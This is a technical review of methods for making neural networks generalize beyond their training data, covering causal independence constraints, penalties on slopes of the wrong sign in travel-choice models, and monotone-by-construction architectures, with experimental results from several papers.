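Designers who want a network to ignore some attribute of its input, such as the lighting in a photograph, may require its output to be statistically independent of that attribute. This can rule out a perfect classifier. Suppose a photographer takes equal numbers of pictures of toy cars and toy trucks, with bright light for 90% of the cars and 10% of the trucks. A classifier that identifies every toy correctly from its shape alone will output "car" for 90% of the bright pictures and 10% of the dim ones. An independence constraint would forbid this classifier because its output is correlated with the lighting. A constraint that compares bright and dim pictures within each category would allow it.

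*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) derives the valid constraint from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. If the category influences the lighting, as with the toys, the independence constraint should apply within each category. If a hidden factor influences both, the constraint may need to apply across all categories together instead. The paper proves that no single independence constraint is valid for all the kinds of shift it considers.

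One experiment tested constraints on small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five categories. Lighting was strongly correlated with category in the two training domains but unrelated to it in the test domain. The domains also contained different toys, so the valid constraint had to apply within each category in each domain.

| Training | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.5% |
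| Output independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| Independent within each domain | 76.2% |
| Independent within each category | 79.7% |
| Independent within each category and domain (valid) | 85.4% |

The invalid constraints did worse than the valid one, but all of them beat ordinary training. A wrong constraint can evidently still discourage a harmful shortcut, but its strength matters a great deal. As Kaur and colleagues increased the penalty's weight, accuracy fell below 40% with the constraint applied only within domains but hardly changed with the valid constraint. They also tuned the methods on validation data resembling the test domain. Someone without such data might choose a much worse weight for an invalid constraint, so the table probably understates the risk of using one.

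A later test shows that even the right constraint can fail. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) compared several methods on Colored MNIST with the colours reversed. Ordinary training scored 27.2%. A penalty that assumed the wrong causal structure scored 21.3%, but results varied too much between runs for the difference from ordinary training to mean much. CIRCE, which assumed the right structure, scored 10.3%, about what a network would get by relying entirely on colour. Behnam and Wang attribute CIRCE's low score to its penalty, which did not overcome the colour shortcut within the training time they allowed.

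Their own method tries three independence constraints and favours the one the network can come closest to satisfying while still predicting well. It chose the right structure in 92% of runs and scored 45.2%, the best result in the comparison but still below the 50% expected from guessing. When they applied it to the PACS images, statistical tests rejected all three constraints, whichever domain they held out. With real images, a designer may therefore have to choose among constraints that are all somewhat wrong.

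### Conditions for a gain in accuracy

A constraint is most likely to reduce error in a new domain if its rule is true there, the method enforces the rule on inputs from that domain, and the rule excludes mistakes that the training data would allow. When an experiment finds no gain, the results can suggest why. If the network follows the rule more closely but error rises, the rule may be false in that domain, or the method may have distorted predictions that were already good. If the network follows the rule on the training inputs but not on the new ones, the method has not enforced it where it was needed. If the network follows the rule on the new inputs but error hardly changes, it may have already learned the rule from the data, or the remaining error may be in the size of the response.

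## Penalising slopes of the wrong sign: the travel-choice experiments

A slope penalty raises a network's training loss whenever the network predicts that a mode of transport would attract more travellers if it cost more. The penalty applies only to the trips in the training data, so it may not correct the network's responses to fares that nobody in the survey paid. Feng and colleagues tested this on travel surveys from Chicago and London. They measured the direction of the responses and the quality of the predictions on trips more expensive than those in training.

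### From a slope to a penalty

Feng and colleagues' network takes the cost and duration of a trip by each mode, and facts about the traveller. It outputs the probabilities of driving, taking public transport, and walking or cycling. The chain rule, which training uses to adjust the weights, also gives the slope of each probability with respect to each input. The method can constrain any of these slopes, including how the probability of driving changes with the train fare. In their experiments, they required only that a mode's probability fall as its own cost rises, which they considered the least controversial rule.

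For each training trip, the method keeps the slopes with the wrong sign, sets the others to zero and adds up the result:

penalty for one trip = sum over modes of max(0, slope of P(i) with respect to the cost of i)

Training adds the total over all trips, multiplied by λ, to the average loss.

Suppose that, for one traveller, an extra dollar on the cost of driving lowers the predicted probability of driving by 3 percentage points, while an extra dollar on the train fare raises the predicted probability of taking the train by 2 points. The driving response adds nothing to the penalty, and the train response adds 0.02. Training will push the train slope down until it is no longer positive, after which the penalty has no further effect. A fall of 0.1 points incurs no penalty, and neither does a fall of 10 points, so the model still has to learn the size of the response from the data.

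Feng and colleagues also tried applying the same penalty to the slopes of the utilities, from which the network computes its probabilities. If a mode's cost affects only that mode's utility, the slope of the probability is the slope of the utility multiplied by P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing that mode. A utility slope of 0.3 with the wrong sign adds 0.075 to the probability penalty for someone with a 50% chance of driving, but only 0.003 for someone with a 99% chance. The utility penalty is 0.3 for both, so it also corrects the responses of travellers whose choices look nearly certain.

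The utility penalty can still let driving's share rise with its cost, because in an ordinary network that cost affects every mode's utility. Suppose driving and the train each have a 50% share, and an extra dollar on driving lowers driving's utility by 0.1 and the train's by 0.3. The utility penalty is zero because driving's utility falls, but driving's share rises at a rate of 5 percentage points per dollar.

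A third version uses the log-likelihood of the observed choice. It constrains only the mode the traveller took and gives more weight to choices with a low predicted probability.

All three versions penalise slopes that have the wrong sign. A more common technique in computer science adds up the squares of all the slopes, so it penalises large slopes whatever their sign. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.0009 for the correct driving response and 0.0004 for the incorrect train response. This technique favours flat curves, which is reasonable if small changes in the input should hardly matter, as with noise in a photograph, but strange for fares, which are expected to affect travel choices.

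### Where the penalty has no effect

In the earlier price example, the network's utility falls by 0.5 for each unit of price up to 5.8 and then rises by 0.3 per unit. If a survey contains 10,000 trips with prices spread evenly from 0 to 6, about 333 have prices above 5.8. The utility slope for each of these is 0.3 in the wrong direction, so the penalty averages 0.01 per trip across the whole survey. The rising curve and the true one typically differ in fit by less than 0.0001 per trip, so even a small λ would rule out the rising curve.

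If the survey stops at 5.8, every training trip has a slope of −0.5 and the penalty is zero, so increasing λ makes no difference. The network still predicts that demand will rise to 59% at a price of 10.

One way to avoid this problem is to compute the penalty at invented trips as well, which requires no sales data. At an invented price of 8, the slope is 0.3 and training would correct it. Feng and colleagues mention a 1996 method by Sill and Abu-Mostafa that penalised violations at invented pairs of inputs, but Feng and colleagues computed their own penalty only at the surveyed trips. Their penalty could therefore improve responses to higher costs only if the network already had some wrong slopes within the training range, and if correcting them also changed the curve beyond that range. The second condition is plausible for a ReLU network, which tends to continue its last slope.

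### The Chicago and London tests

The Chicago survey, from 2018–2019, had 26,099 trips, about 70% of them by car. The London data had 81,086 trips, with a more even mix of modes. For each city, Feng and colleagues made the random and sorted splits described earlier, with 7,000 trips for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. In the sorted split, the test set is the most expensive fifth of trips, measured by driving cost in Chicago and by public transport fare in London. Because many travel surveys are small, they also made a small random dataset for each city, with 1,000 trips for training and validation and 500 for testing.

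The network had four hidden layers of 100 units each. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.0001 to 100 and used the validation trips to choose among them, weighing predictive power against regularity. They trained every version ten times and averaged the results. Strong regularity is the share of test trips for which a mode's predicted probability falls when its cost rises.

On the expensive trips, all three penalties improved both measures in both cities:

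| Model | Chicago log-likelihood | Chicago strong regularity | London log-likelihood | London strong regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | −1356.1 | 31.7% | −1137.9 | 18.5% |
| Probability penalty | −1243.5 | 85.7% | −1110.4 | 96.8% |
| Utility penalty | −1167.9 | 92.3% | −1108.4 | 97.9% |
| Log-likelihood penalty | −1232.4 | 86.5% | −1112.1 | 90.7% |
| Logit | −2025.7 | 98.4% | −1301.6 | 98.0% |

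Most of the unpenalised networks' failures on strong regularity were slopes of the wrong sign rather than flat curves, so the networks were far worse than that measure alone implies. The London networks passed the weak test, which allows a flat response, for only 20.7% of the expensive trips. For the rest, they predicted that public transport would gain passengers if its fare went up. With the utility penalty, the networks passed the weak test for 98.4% of these trips.

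The improvement in prediction was more modest. The utility penalty raised the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to travellers' actual choices from 51% to 56% in Chicago and from 56.6% to 57.5% in London. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 78.9% in Chicago and from 77.7% to 79.4% in London. The London gain in log-likelihood is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real but not large. The standard error accounts for variation between training runs but not for the choice of test trips.

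The penalty also made the ten Chicago runs more alike. The standard deviation of their log-likelihoods was 134 without it and 28 with the utility penalty. One would expect this if the cheaper trips did not fully determine the response to high costs, so that it depended largely on the random seed. The penalty ruled out many of the worse responses.

The unpenalised networks already had wrong slopes in training, with a strong regularity of 88.1% in Chicago and 73.6% in London. The London fares may explain the lower figure. At least a quarter of the training trips had a public transport fare of zero, and at least another quarter had a fare of exactly £1.50. The network therefore had to learn much of its fare response by comparing free trips with £1.50 trips, which probably differed in other ways too.

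With the utility penalty, strong regularity on the training trips rose to 99.8% in Chicago and 99.1% in London. On the expensive trips it was 92.3% in Chicago and 97.9% in London. Most, but not all, of the correction therefore carried over to higher costs. An analyst who checked only the Chicago training trips would have missed the remaining failures.

Predictions improved on expensive trips but got somewhat worse on cheap ones. In London, the utility penalty lowered the log-likelihood from −4554.5 to −4806.0 on the training trips and from −698.5 to −713.6 on the validation trips. Someone who chose λ by validation log-likelihood alone would have rejected this setting. The probability penalty did nearly as well on the expensive trips and left the validation log-likelihood almost unchanged, at −699.7, so the London improvement doesn't depend on accepting much worse predictions within the training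 domain.

### Random splits and small samples

The penalty had less to correct when the test trips resembled the training trips. The table shows the results of the probability penalty on the random splits. The log-likelihoods for the small samples are closer to zero mainly because those test sets had 500 trips instead of 2,000.

| Random split | Log-likelihood without penalty | With penalty | Strong regularity without penalty | With penalty |
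|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 10,000 trips | −1351.9 | −1344.3 | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| London, 10,000 trips | −1292.0 | −1288.6 | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Chicago, 1,000 trips | −375.1 | −367.9 | 66.4% | 98.5% |
| London, 1,000 trips | −322.6 | −328.8 | 90.4% | 99.9% |

With 10,000 trips, the penalty improved the log-likelihood by 0.6% in Chicago and 0.3% in London. On the sorted splits, the utility penalty improved it by 13.9% and 2.6%. The gain on the small Chicago sample was 1.9%, with a much larger rise in regularity. Feng and colleagues compare the penalty to a Bayesian prior, which matters more when there are fewer data. A test on expensive trips is similar, because the training data contain very little information about them, however many cheap trips the survey records.

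The small London sample is an exception. There the probability penalty made predictions worse, while the utility penalty improved the log-likelihood to −317.8. On the small Chicago sample the utility penalty barely changed the log-likelihood and lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 67.6%. No version was best in every case, so an analyst would also have to choose between them using validation data.

The strength of the penalty also matters. On the large random samples, predictions changed little up to a λ of about 0.1 for the probability penalty and got noticeably worse above 10. On the small Chicago sample, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 improved both prediction and regularity. But raising it from 0.1 to 100 with the utility penalty worsened the log-likelihood by 4.8% and increased strong regularity by only 2 percentage points.

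Penalising the size of the slopes failed. On the large Chicago sample, it lowered strong regularity from 88.8% to between 70.6% and 85.7%, depending on the version, and all three versions predicted slightly worse than the unpenalised network. As the penalty weight λ grew, the demand curves became almost flat, so weak regularity approached 100% while strong regularity approached zero. Feng and colleagues did not report results for this penalty on the sorted splits, so they show only that it fails in-domain.

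### A model that was already regular

The penalty did harm in one of the sorted tests. This involved TasteNet, the hybrid of a network and a logit, which Han and colleagues proposed in 2022. In TasteNet, two travellers can respond differently to cost, but each one's utility changes at a constant rate as the cost rises. In Chicago, TasteNet had a strong regularity of 100% without any penalty, on both the cheap and the expensive trips. Adding a penalty made its predictions on the expensive trips much worse:

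| Chicago, sorted split | Log-likelihood, training trips | Log-likelihood, expensive trips | Strong regularity, expensive trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteNet, no penalty | −4847.9 | −1485.9 | 100% |
| Probability penalty | −4600.0 | −1873.7 | 98.0% |
| Utility penalty | −4595.5 | −1901.4 | 97.8% |
| Log-likelihood penalty | −4590.9 | −2003.9 | 98.1% |
| Hard constraint (exponential) | −4572.7 | −1995.0 | 96.9% |
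| Logit | −4720.0 | −2025.7 | 98.4% |

It is odd that the penalties had any effect, since the model trained without them ended up with no slopes of the wrong sign. They may have acted early in training, when some slopes could still have had the wrong sign. Even more oddly, the penalised versions fitted the training trips better than the unpenalised one did. A penalty cannot improve the best fit a model can achieve on its training data, so the unpenalised runs must have stopped well short of their best fit. They fitted the cheap trips less closely than even the plain logit did.

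So the comparison is partly between a poorly fitted model and several well-fitted ones. The well-fitted versions all did badly on the expensive trips, as did the logit, which suggests that much of the error came from the constant rate of response that these models share. A coefficient that suits driving costs of up to $11 may greatly exaggerate the effect of the costs and journey times in the test set, where the average driving cost was $16. If so, the penalty led training to a better fit on the cheap trips that happened to extrapolate worse, rather than making TasteNet too regular.

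This explanation would not have helped anyone choose a model in advance, because the penalised versions also did better on the validation trips (about −660 against −683). An analyst following the usual procedure would therefore have picked one of them.

In London, TasteNet was irregular without constraints, and adding them helped. The probability penalty raised its strong regularity on expensive trips from 31.3% to 87.8% and its log-likelihood from −1221.1 to −1170.2. A hard constraint on the sign of the cost coefficient improved both more, to 98.2% and −1150.1. None of these versions predicted as well as the penalised ordinary network. Feng and colleagues conclude that soft and hard constraints do not necessarily help when a model is already highly regular.

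### How far a sorted split resembles a new city

Feng and colleagues compare the sorted split to a government's studying congestion charging in one city before introducing it in another. In both cases, the new prices can lie outside the range of the old ones. But most of what might make people in two cities choose differently, such as safety at bus stops or the status attached to car ownership, stays nearly constant within one survey.

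Feng's team split the data by trip rather than by person, so some people may appear in both the training and test sets. One person's bus journey could be in the training set and their more expensive rail journey in the test set. Wang and colleagues, working with the same London data, found that 80.5% of the test trips in a random split belonged to people who also had trips in the training set. The overlap should be smaller in Feng's sample of 10,000 trips.

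The costs are also uncertain. For Chicago, the researchers estimated missing driving and train costs from similar trips, and the networks learned partly from these estimates. A good log-likelihood also doesn't show that the networks correctly predict how travellers respond to a price change. A survey before and after a fare increase would test this better.

Slopes of the wrong sign may not always be mistakes. In *DeepLogit*, Oon, Mepparambath and Feng (2025) used fare-card records of about 4.5 million journeys to study how passengers in Singapore choose between public transport routes. One of their unconstrained networks predicted that a slightly higher fare would make a route more attractive when fares were near the minimum. Others predicted that a longer ride would make a route more attractive for trips under 40 minutes. The researchers suggest that some passengers deliberately take indirect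 routes and run errands on the way, because Singapore allows 45 minutes for a transfer without charging a new fare. They suspect that similar behaviour explains the fare result.

If so, the wrong slope is a real pattern in Singapore, and removing it should reduce accuracy there. When Oon and colleagues fixed the coefficients for fare, time and transfers at the values from a logit model, the accuracy of their best network fell slightly, from 83.6% to 82.9%. A city with different transfer rules would not have this pattern, so the constrained network might predict choices there better than the unconstrained one, but the study used random splits within Singapore and did not test this.

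Fixing a coefficient also proved weaker than constraining a slope. One constrained network had a fixed negative coefficient for walking time, yet it still predicted that a route would become more attractive as walking time increased to about 15 minutes. Other terms in the network could outweigh the coefficient. A slope penalty of the kind used in Chicago and London would have penalised this, because it applies to the network's whole response to walking time.

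### A penalty based on a straight line

Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, proposed a different penalty for networks that predict a quantity. They predicted the number of ride-hailing trips between pairs of areas in Chicago, with the rule that trips should not decrease as, for instance, job density increases. They report that the penalty reduced mean squared error on real data by 20–30%, a much larger gain in prediction than in most of the travel-choice experiments.

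For each batch of training examples, the method fits a straight line to the network's predictions as a function of the chosen input. It then sorts the examples by prediction and compares each with the next. Wherever the line rises more than the prediction does, the method adds the squared difference to the penalty.

This penalty doesn't measure whether slopes have the wrong sign. If the input takes the values 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 1, 4 and 5 obey the rule that predictions should rise with the input. The method still penalises them, because the fitted line rises by 2 at each step and the second prediction step is only 1. Predictions of 5, 3 and 1 break the rule at every step, but their penalty is zero because the fitted line also slopes downwards and matches them perfectly. Salim and colleagues expect the line to slope upwards, but their formula doesn't require it. The penalty favours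 straight relationships in either direction, so a gain in accuracy from using it is weak evidence for monotonicity.

The gains are less consistent than the headline figure implies. The researchers combined four network designs with five inputs and tried five penalty strengths for each combination. At the best strength for each combination, the change in error ranged from a 2% increase to a 36% reduction, with a median reduction of about 13%. Only six of the 20 combinations improved by 20% or more. Picking the best of five results also favours the penalty, because some strengths will do well by chance. Of the 100 penalised results, 44 had a higher error than the network without a penalty, including 16 of the 25 for the network with one hidden layer.

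At the best setting, the convolutional network's mean squared error fell but its mean absolute error rose for all five inputs. Salim and colleagues suggest that the penalty mainly reduces large errors.

These experiments don't test transfer directly. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the pairs of areas to training and 20% to testing, so most areas in the test pairs probably also appeared in training pairs. They also chose the penalty strength using the same 80/20 split, with no separate data for the final test.

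### Borrowing a response from a choice model

A slope penalty works by adjusting a network's weights. Wang and colleagues point out that this is incompatible with how tabular foundation models such as Mitra and TabPFN make predictions. Their alternative is the adapter mentioned earlier, which uses the foundation model's predictions to calculate a correction and adds it to the utilities of a logit.

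The adapter first fits the logit with cost coefficients that must be negative, then freezes them and trains only the correction. If it trained both together, the correction could absorb part of the effect of cost, and many different cost coefficients would fit equally well. The adapter's response to cost always has the right sign, but only if the analyst holds the foundation model's original predictions fixed while changing the fare. Recomputing them reintroduces the foundation model's irregular responses.

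In their first paper, Wang and colleagues reported that the adapter was up to 13 percentage points more accurate than a logit. When they later tested it on people and households absent from the training data, the largest gain was 6.8 points and the gain in London was 1.5. Even within one survey, therefore, testing on new people can remove much of the apparent advantage. They did not test transfer to a new city in either paper.

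Villarraga and Daziano (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, also combine a simple choice model with a network, but they let the data decide how much the network contributes. In simplified form, the utility is

simple model + σ × network's contribution

and training penalises σ², so the model falls back on the simple part unless the data support something more complicated. This should reduce the irregularities that arise from small samples. It is less clear that it would help at unfamiliar fares. Since σ is the same for all trips, a large survey of cheap trips could justify a large σ, and the network's contribution would then apply to expensive trips as well. Falling back on the simple model is no guarantee either, given how badly the logit predicted the expensive trips in Chicago.

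### Tests between real cities

Abdullah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *School travel mode choice in two medium-sized south Asian cities*, trained models to predict how students travel to school in Kandy, Sri Lanka, and in Sahiwal, Pakistan. They then applied each city's models to the other city, using the variables that both datasets shared. A sorted split imitates this kind of test. The best models within each city were ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks.

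The transferred models lost much accuracy and made systematic errors in predicting travel modes. The losses depended on the direction of transfer. To see what had changed, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. In the new city, the models relied less on spatial information and disproportionately on cost.

In both cities, the models had learned that higher costs for a mode went with continued use of that mode. Abdullah and colleagues interpret this as families continuing to pay because they had no good alternative. Distance could produce a similar association, since longer journeys cost more. In either case, the association helps predict who uses which mode, but it does not mean that raising the price would attract more students.

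A slope penalty would discourage a model from using this association. Because the association holds in both cities, the penalty might reduce accuracy in both, while making the forecast of what would happen if fares rose more believable. Accuracy and regularity improved together in the sorted splits in Chicago and London, but here regularity could well improve while accuracy falls. This is a conjecture, because the study did not include a slope penalty.

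The direction of transfer also matters in larger comparisons. *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility* (2026) trained DeepGravity, a neural network that predicts the number of people travelling between places, on one US state at a time and tested it on the others. Performance varied widely from place to place, and a model trained on one state could do well on a second while a model trained on the second did poorly on the first. The sorted splits test only the step from cheap trips to expensive ones. An experiment with a slope penalty in two real cities would have to train in each and test in the other, because a gain in one direction would not be enough to expect a gain in both.

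## Networks that are monotone by construction

The slope penalties in the Chicago and London tests left some wrong responses on expensive trips, because training checked the slopes only at the surveyed trips. A designer can prevent these errors by choosing a network whose structure rules out slopes of the wrong sign at every input, whatever weights training produces.

### Non-negative weights

The first monotone networks restricted the signs of the weights. Suppose that no weight is negative and that the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum (the ReLU, for example), never decreases. The proof that the output can't fall when an input rises takes two lines:

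1. If some inputs rise and none fall, no sum with non-negative weights falls, and neither does an increasing function of that sum.
2. The outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next, so the same holds for every layer up to the last.

If the output should fall as the price rises, the designer feeds in the negative of the price. Inputs without a monotonicity rule, such as age, can have first-layer weights of either sign. Training still adjusts unrestricted numbers, and the network uses their absolute values or squares as the non-negative weights.

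In the earlier price example, the network's utility was 2 − 0.5x + 0.8 × max(0, x − 5.8), and the last term made demand rise with price above 5.8. A ReLU network with non-negative weights and −x as its input can't contain that term. It could compute −1 + 0.5 × max(0, 6 − x), which equals the true utility up to a price of 6 and then stays flat. With that function, it would predict demand of 27% at a price of 10, where the unconstrained network predicts 59% and true demand is 5%. It could also compute −3 + 0.5 × max(0, 10 − x), which fits the training prices just as well and gives the correct 5%.

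### The cost in expressiveness

Non-negative weights rule out some correct curves as well as slopes of the wrong sign. A curve is convex if its slope never decreases from left to right. The ReLU is convex and never decreases, so applying it to a convex function gives another convex function. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights also gives a convex function. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is therefore convex, however many layers it has. It can represent a utility that falls steeply over the first pound of a fare and gently after that, but not one that falls gently up to £5 and steeply above.

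*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy on synthetic data whose true rule contained the curve log(1 + x), which flattens as x grows. With ReLU units, the learned curve was almost straight, and its root-mean-square error was 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1. With tanh units, which are not convex, the error was 0.036.

Tanh units level off at both ends, so a network built from them has a highest and a lowest possible output. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that such a network can't continue a rising trend far beyond its training data. These networks are also hard to train, because poor starting weights can put many units in their flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero.

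Sartor and colleagues proved that a monotone network doesn't need units that level off at both ends. Successive layers can level off on opposite sides instead. The ReLU, max(0, z), is flat on the left, and its reflection, min(0, z), is flat on the right. Together they can form a step:

max(0, 1 + min(0, az − 0.5))

This is 0 for low z, climbs to 1 and stays there, and the climb is almost vertical when a is large.

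With three hidden layers of this kind, a network can pass through any finite set of points that obeys the rule. The first layer draws boundaries between pairs of points. The next two combine the boundaries into nested regions, each containing exactly the points whose outputs reach a certain level. The output layer adds the increase from each level to the next, which requires only non-negative weights. Earlier proofs relied on activation functions that jump between two values. Gradient descent can't train networks that use them, because the functions' slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

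Their final design multiplies ReLU(x) by positive weights and ReLU(−x) by negative weights. Since ReLU(−x) never increases with x, a negative multiple of it never decreases, so the network stays monotone. Training can therefore use weights of either sign and the usual initial values.

On five standard datasets, this design matched or beat eight other monotone methods. Its mean squared error in predicting cars' fuel consumption was 7.34, compared with 10.31 for a network with non-negative weights and sigmoid units, which level off at both ends like tanh. The two performed almost equally in predicting loan defaults, with accuracies of 65.4% and 65.2%. All the tests were in-domain and none included an unconstrained network, so they can't show whether the constraint raises or lowers accuracy.

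A more expressive network is also less constrained outside the training data. In the price example, a convex utility that fits the training prices can't fall by more than 0.5 per unit above a price of 6, so predicted demand at a price of 10 must lie between 5% and 27%. The more flexible design could predict anything from 0% to 27%.

Wang and colleagues tried a monotone network with non-negative weights and ReLU units on their choice surveys. It predicted slightly more choices correctly than a logit on the wearable devices survey (64.0% against 62.8%) and slightly fewer on Swissmetro, but in London it predicted 52.6% correctly, compared with 70.8% for the logit. Convexity alone can't explain the London result, because the logit's straight-line utilities are convex too. The network may have trained badly or made poor use of its other inputs.

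### Lattices

A lattice enforces the rule through a table of values. A small increasing function first converts each input to a number between 0 and 1. The lattice stores one output for every combination of zeros and ones, and interpolates between them. With two inputs, u and v, it stores four outputs:

| | v = 0 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | a | c |
| u = 1 | b | d |

The slope with respect to u is

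(1 − v) × (b − a) + v × (d − c)

which can't be negative if b ≥ a and d ≥ c. Two similar inequalities cover v.

Suppose a lender's table gives a default risk of 2% for low debt and no missed payments, 10% for high debt alone, 20% for many missed payments alone, and 50% for both. For a borrower halfway up the scale of missed payments, moving from low to high debt raises the risk by 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 30 = 19 percentage points.

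The table doubles in size with each input, so a lattice with 12 inputs stores 4,096 outputs. Tan used lattices of this size with a stricter condition that is easier to enforce during training. The condition requires each input to matter at least as much when the others are high as when they are low, as debt does in the lender's table. That would exclude inputs that partly duplicate each other, such as two measures of the same debt.

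Deep lattice networks stack lattices in layers. In the comparison by Sartor and colleagues, these networks did worse than the simple network with sigmoid units on all five datasets, with a mean squared error of 13.34 on fuel consumption.

### A limited slope plus a straight line

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, allow weights of either sign but limit how steep the network can be. They build a network g whose slope with respect to each input always lies between −s and s, a property called Lipschitz continuity, and add a straight line:

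f(x) = g(x) + s × x

The function f is the sum of g, whose slope lies between -s and s, and a line of slope s. The slope of f therefore lies between 0 and 2s, so f never decreases. For several monotone inputs, f includes one such line for each.

Kitouni and colleagues limit the slope of g by adding up the absolute weights leaving each unit and scaling them down if the total is too large. No layer can then magnify a change by more than its share of s. ReLU networks lose flexibility under this limit and can't even reproduce |x| when s is 1, so the method uses an activation that sorts the hidden values instead of setting the negative ones to zero.

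This design also limits the size of the response. In the price example with s = 0.5, utility could fall by at most 1 per unit of price, so predicted demand at a price of 10 would lie between 1% and 27%. But with s below 0.25, the network couldn't represent the true slope of −0.5.

An early demonstration trained networks on noisy points around the curve log(x), leaving one region without data. When that region lay beyond the last points, ordinary networks' predictions there depended largely on the noise in the last one or two points, and could fall as x rose. The monotone networks' predictions rose in every trial, even when the last points suggested a decline. The results are plots without error figures, so they show only that the predictions moved in the right direction.

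Kitouni and colleagues designed the method for the LHCb experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which must decide in real time which particle collisions to keep. Interesting particles travel a measurable distance before they decay. But at the longest distances, most of the simulated training examples were background, such as particles produced by collisions with the detector itself, so an ordinary network learned to reject long-distance cases. The physicists wanted to keep them because an undiscovered particle might live longer than any in the training data. A network whose score could not fall as distance increased kept them, but it detected a few per cent fewer of the known particles overall. This constraint did not match the training data, but the physicists accepted the loss of in-domain accuracy to get the behaviour they wanted on cases they could not simulate.

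### Correcting an ordinary network as it predicts

In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) argue that lattices and similar designs restrict too tightly the functions a model can represent. They train an ordinary ReLU network and correct each prediction as it is requested. For demand, a solver can replace the prediction at a given price with the lowest demand the network predicts at that price or any lower one, or with the highest it predicts at that price or any higher one. Either correction gives a curve that never rises with price.

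The two versions can differ greatly. In the price example, with prices limited to between 0 and 10, searching lower prices gives 29% at a price of 10. Searching higher prices gives 59% at every price above about 3.3, because the network predicts 59% at 10. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever version has the lower training error, which here would be the one that searches lower prices.

In the tests, ordinary networks often broke the monotonicity rule, in one case for 98% of examples. Correcting them hardly changed their accuracy. On fuel consumption, the mean squared error was 9.33 before correction and between 9.19 and 9.63 after it, depending on which inputs the rule covered. The search made each prediction take up to a few seconds longer.

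### Penalties and built-in constraints on synthetic risk data

Tan compared penalties with built-in constraints on synthetic risk data modelled on credit scoring. Each record lists a borrower's exposure, such as the use of a credit limit, over 24 periods. The rule is that higher exposure in any period must never lower the risk score.

The constrained network reads the periods in order and keeps two running values:

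e ← α × e + g₁(x)

m ← max(m, g₂(x))

The first is a total that gives more weight to recent exposure, because α is between 0 and 1. The second is the worst exposure so far. Both g₁ and g₂ are increasing functions, which the network can learn using non-negative weights, and the final score increases with e and m. Every step preserves order, so the two-line proof for layers also applies to successive periods.

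The unconstrained models were two recurrent networks, which also read the periods in order, and a network that received only five summaries of each history: the total, mean, maximum, minimum and last value. To train the penalised versions of the recurrent networks, Tan made five copies of each training record, raised some exposures in each copy, and penalised the network whenever it scored a copy lower than the original.

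Tan then tested each model on 128,724 pairs of histories in which one history had higher exposure and neither was lower in any period:

| Model | Pairs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 38.5–40.4% |
| Penalised (λ = 1) | 34.5–35.6% |
| Monotone by construction | 0% |

More than half the pairs raised exposure in only one period, and some came from a deliberate search for failures. When Tan raised exposures at random and risk depended on the highest exposure, the unconstrained models broke the rule in 9–14% of pairs and the penalised models in 6–7%. When risk depended on how far that exposure exceeded a threshold, the unconstrained models broke it in 32–41% of pairs and the penalised models in 28–29%.

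The penalty achieved far less here than in the travel experiments, where it raised strong regularity on expensive London trips from 18.5% to 97.9%. Feng and colleagues had tuned its strength, whereas Tan tried only one value and acknowledges that a stronger penalty would have reduced violations but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Tan's penalty also squared each violation, so a fall of 0.01 in the score added only 0.0001 to the loss, but the test counted any fall larger than rounding error. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a well-tuned penalty can do, though it better supports using a monotone architecture when no violations are acceptable.

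Tan measured prediction with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower with a bad outcome has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The constraint caused little or no loss of AUC in-domain. Across five risk rules and both unconstrained recurrent networks, the confidence intervals excluded a loss of more than 0.0017.

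The two running values were not enough for every monotone rule. When risk depended on the longest unbroken run of high exposure, the network's AUC was 0.806, compared with a best possible 0.833. Neither running value records whether high exposures were consecutive. When risk depended only on the first eight periods, the network's AUC was 0.689, compared with a best possible 0.761. In each case, adding one running value suited to the rule closed the gap without breaking monotonicity.

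### Monotone models on shifted inputs

For the shift test, Tan multiplied every exposure in the test data by a factor of up to eight and left the outcomes unchanged, as if prices and debts had all risen together. Tan calls this a covariate shift, but the relation between exposure and risk also changes, because an exposure of 8 has the same risk as an exposure of 1 had in training. The order of the borrowers stays the same, so a model can still rank them well. The table includes results from a related test of the same shift on models using 11 or 12 hand-made features, such as recent averages and counts of high exposures.

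| Model | AUC, original inputs | AUC, inputs × 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone network, hand-made features | 0.851–0.852 | 0.848 |
| Monotone network, five summaries | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| Monotone recurrent network | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| Unconstrained recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Monotone boosted trees, hand-made features | 0.852 | 0.784–0.790 |
| Unconstrained recurrent network (simple) | 0.852 | 0.736 |

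The monotone models always satisfied the rule, but their AUCs on the scaled inputs ranged from 0.784 to 0.848. Some did worse than the LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer. Satisfying the rule did not by itself determine how well a model ranked borrowers under this shift.

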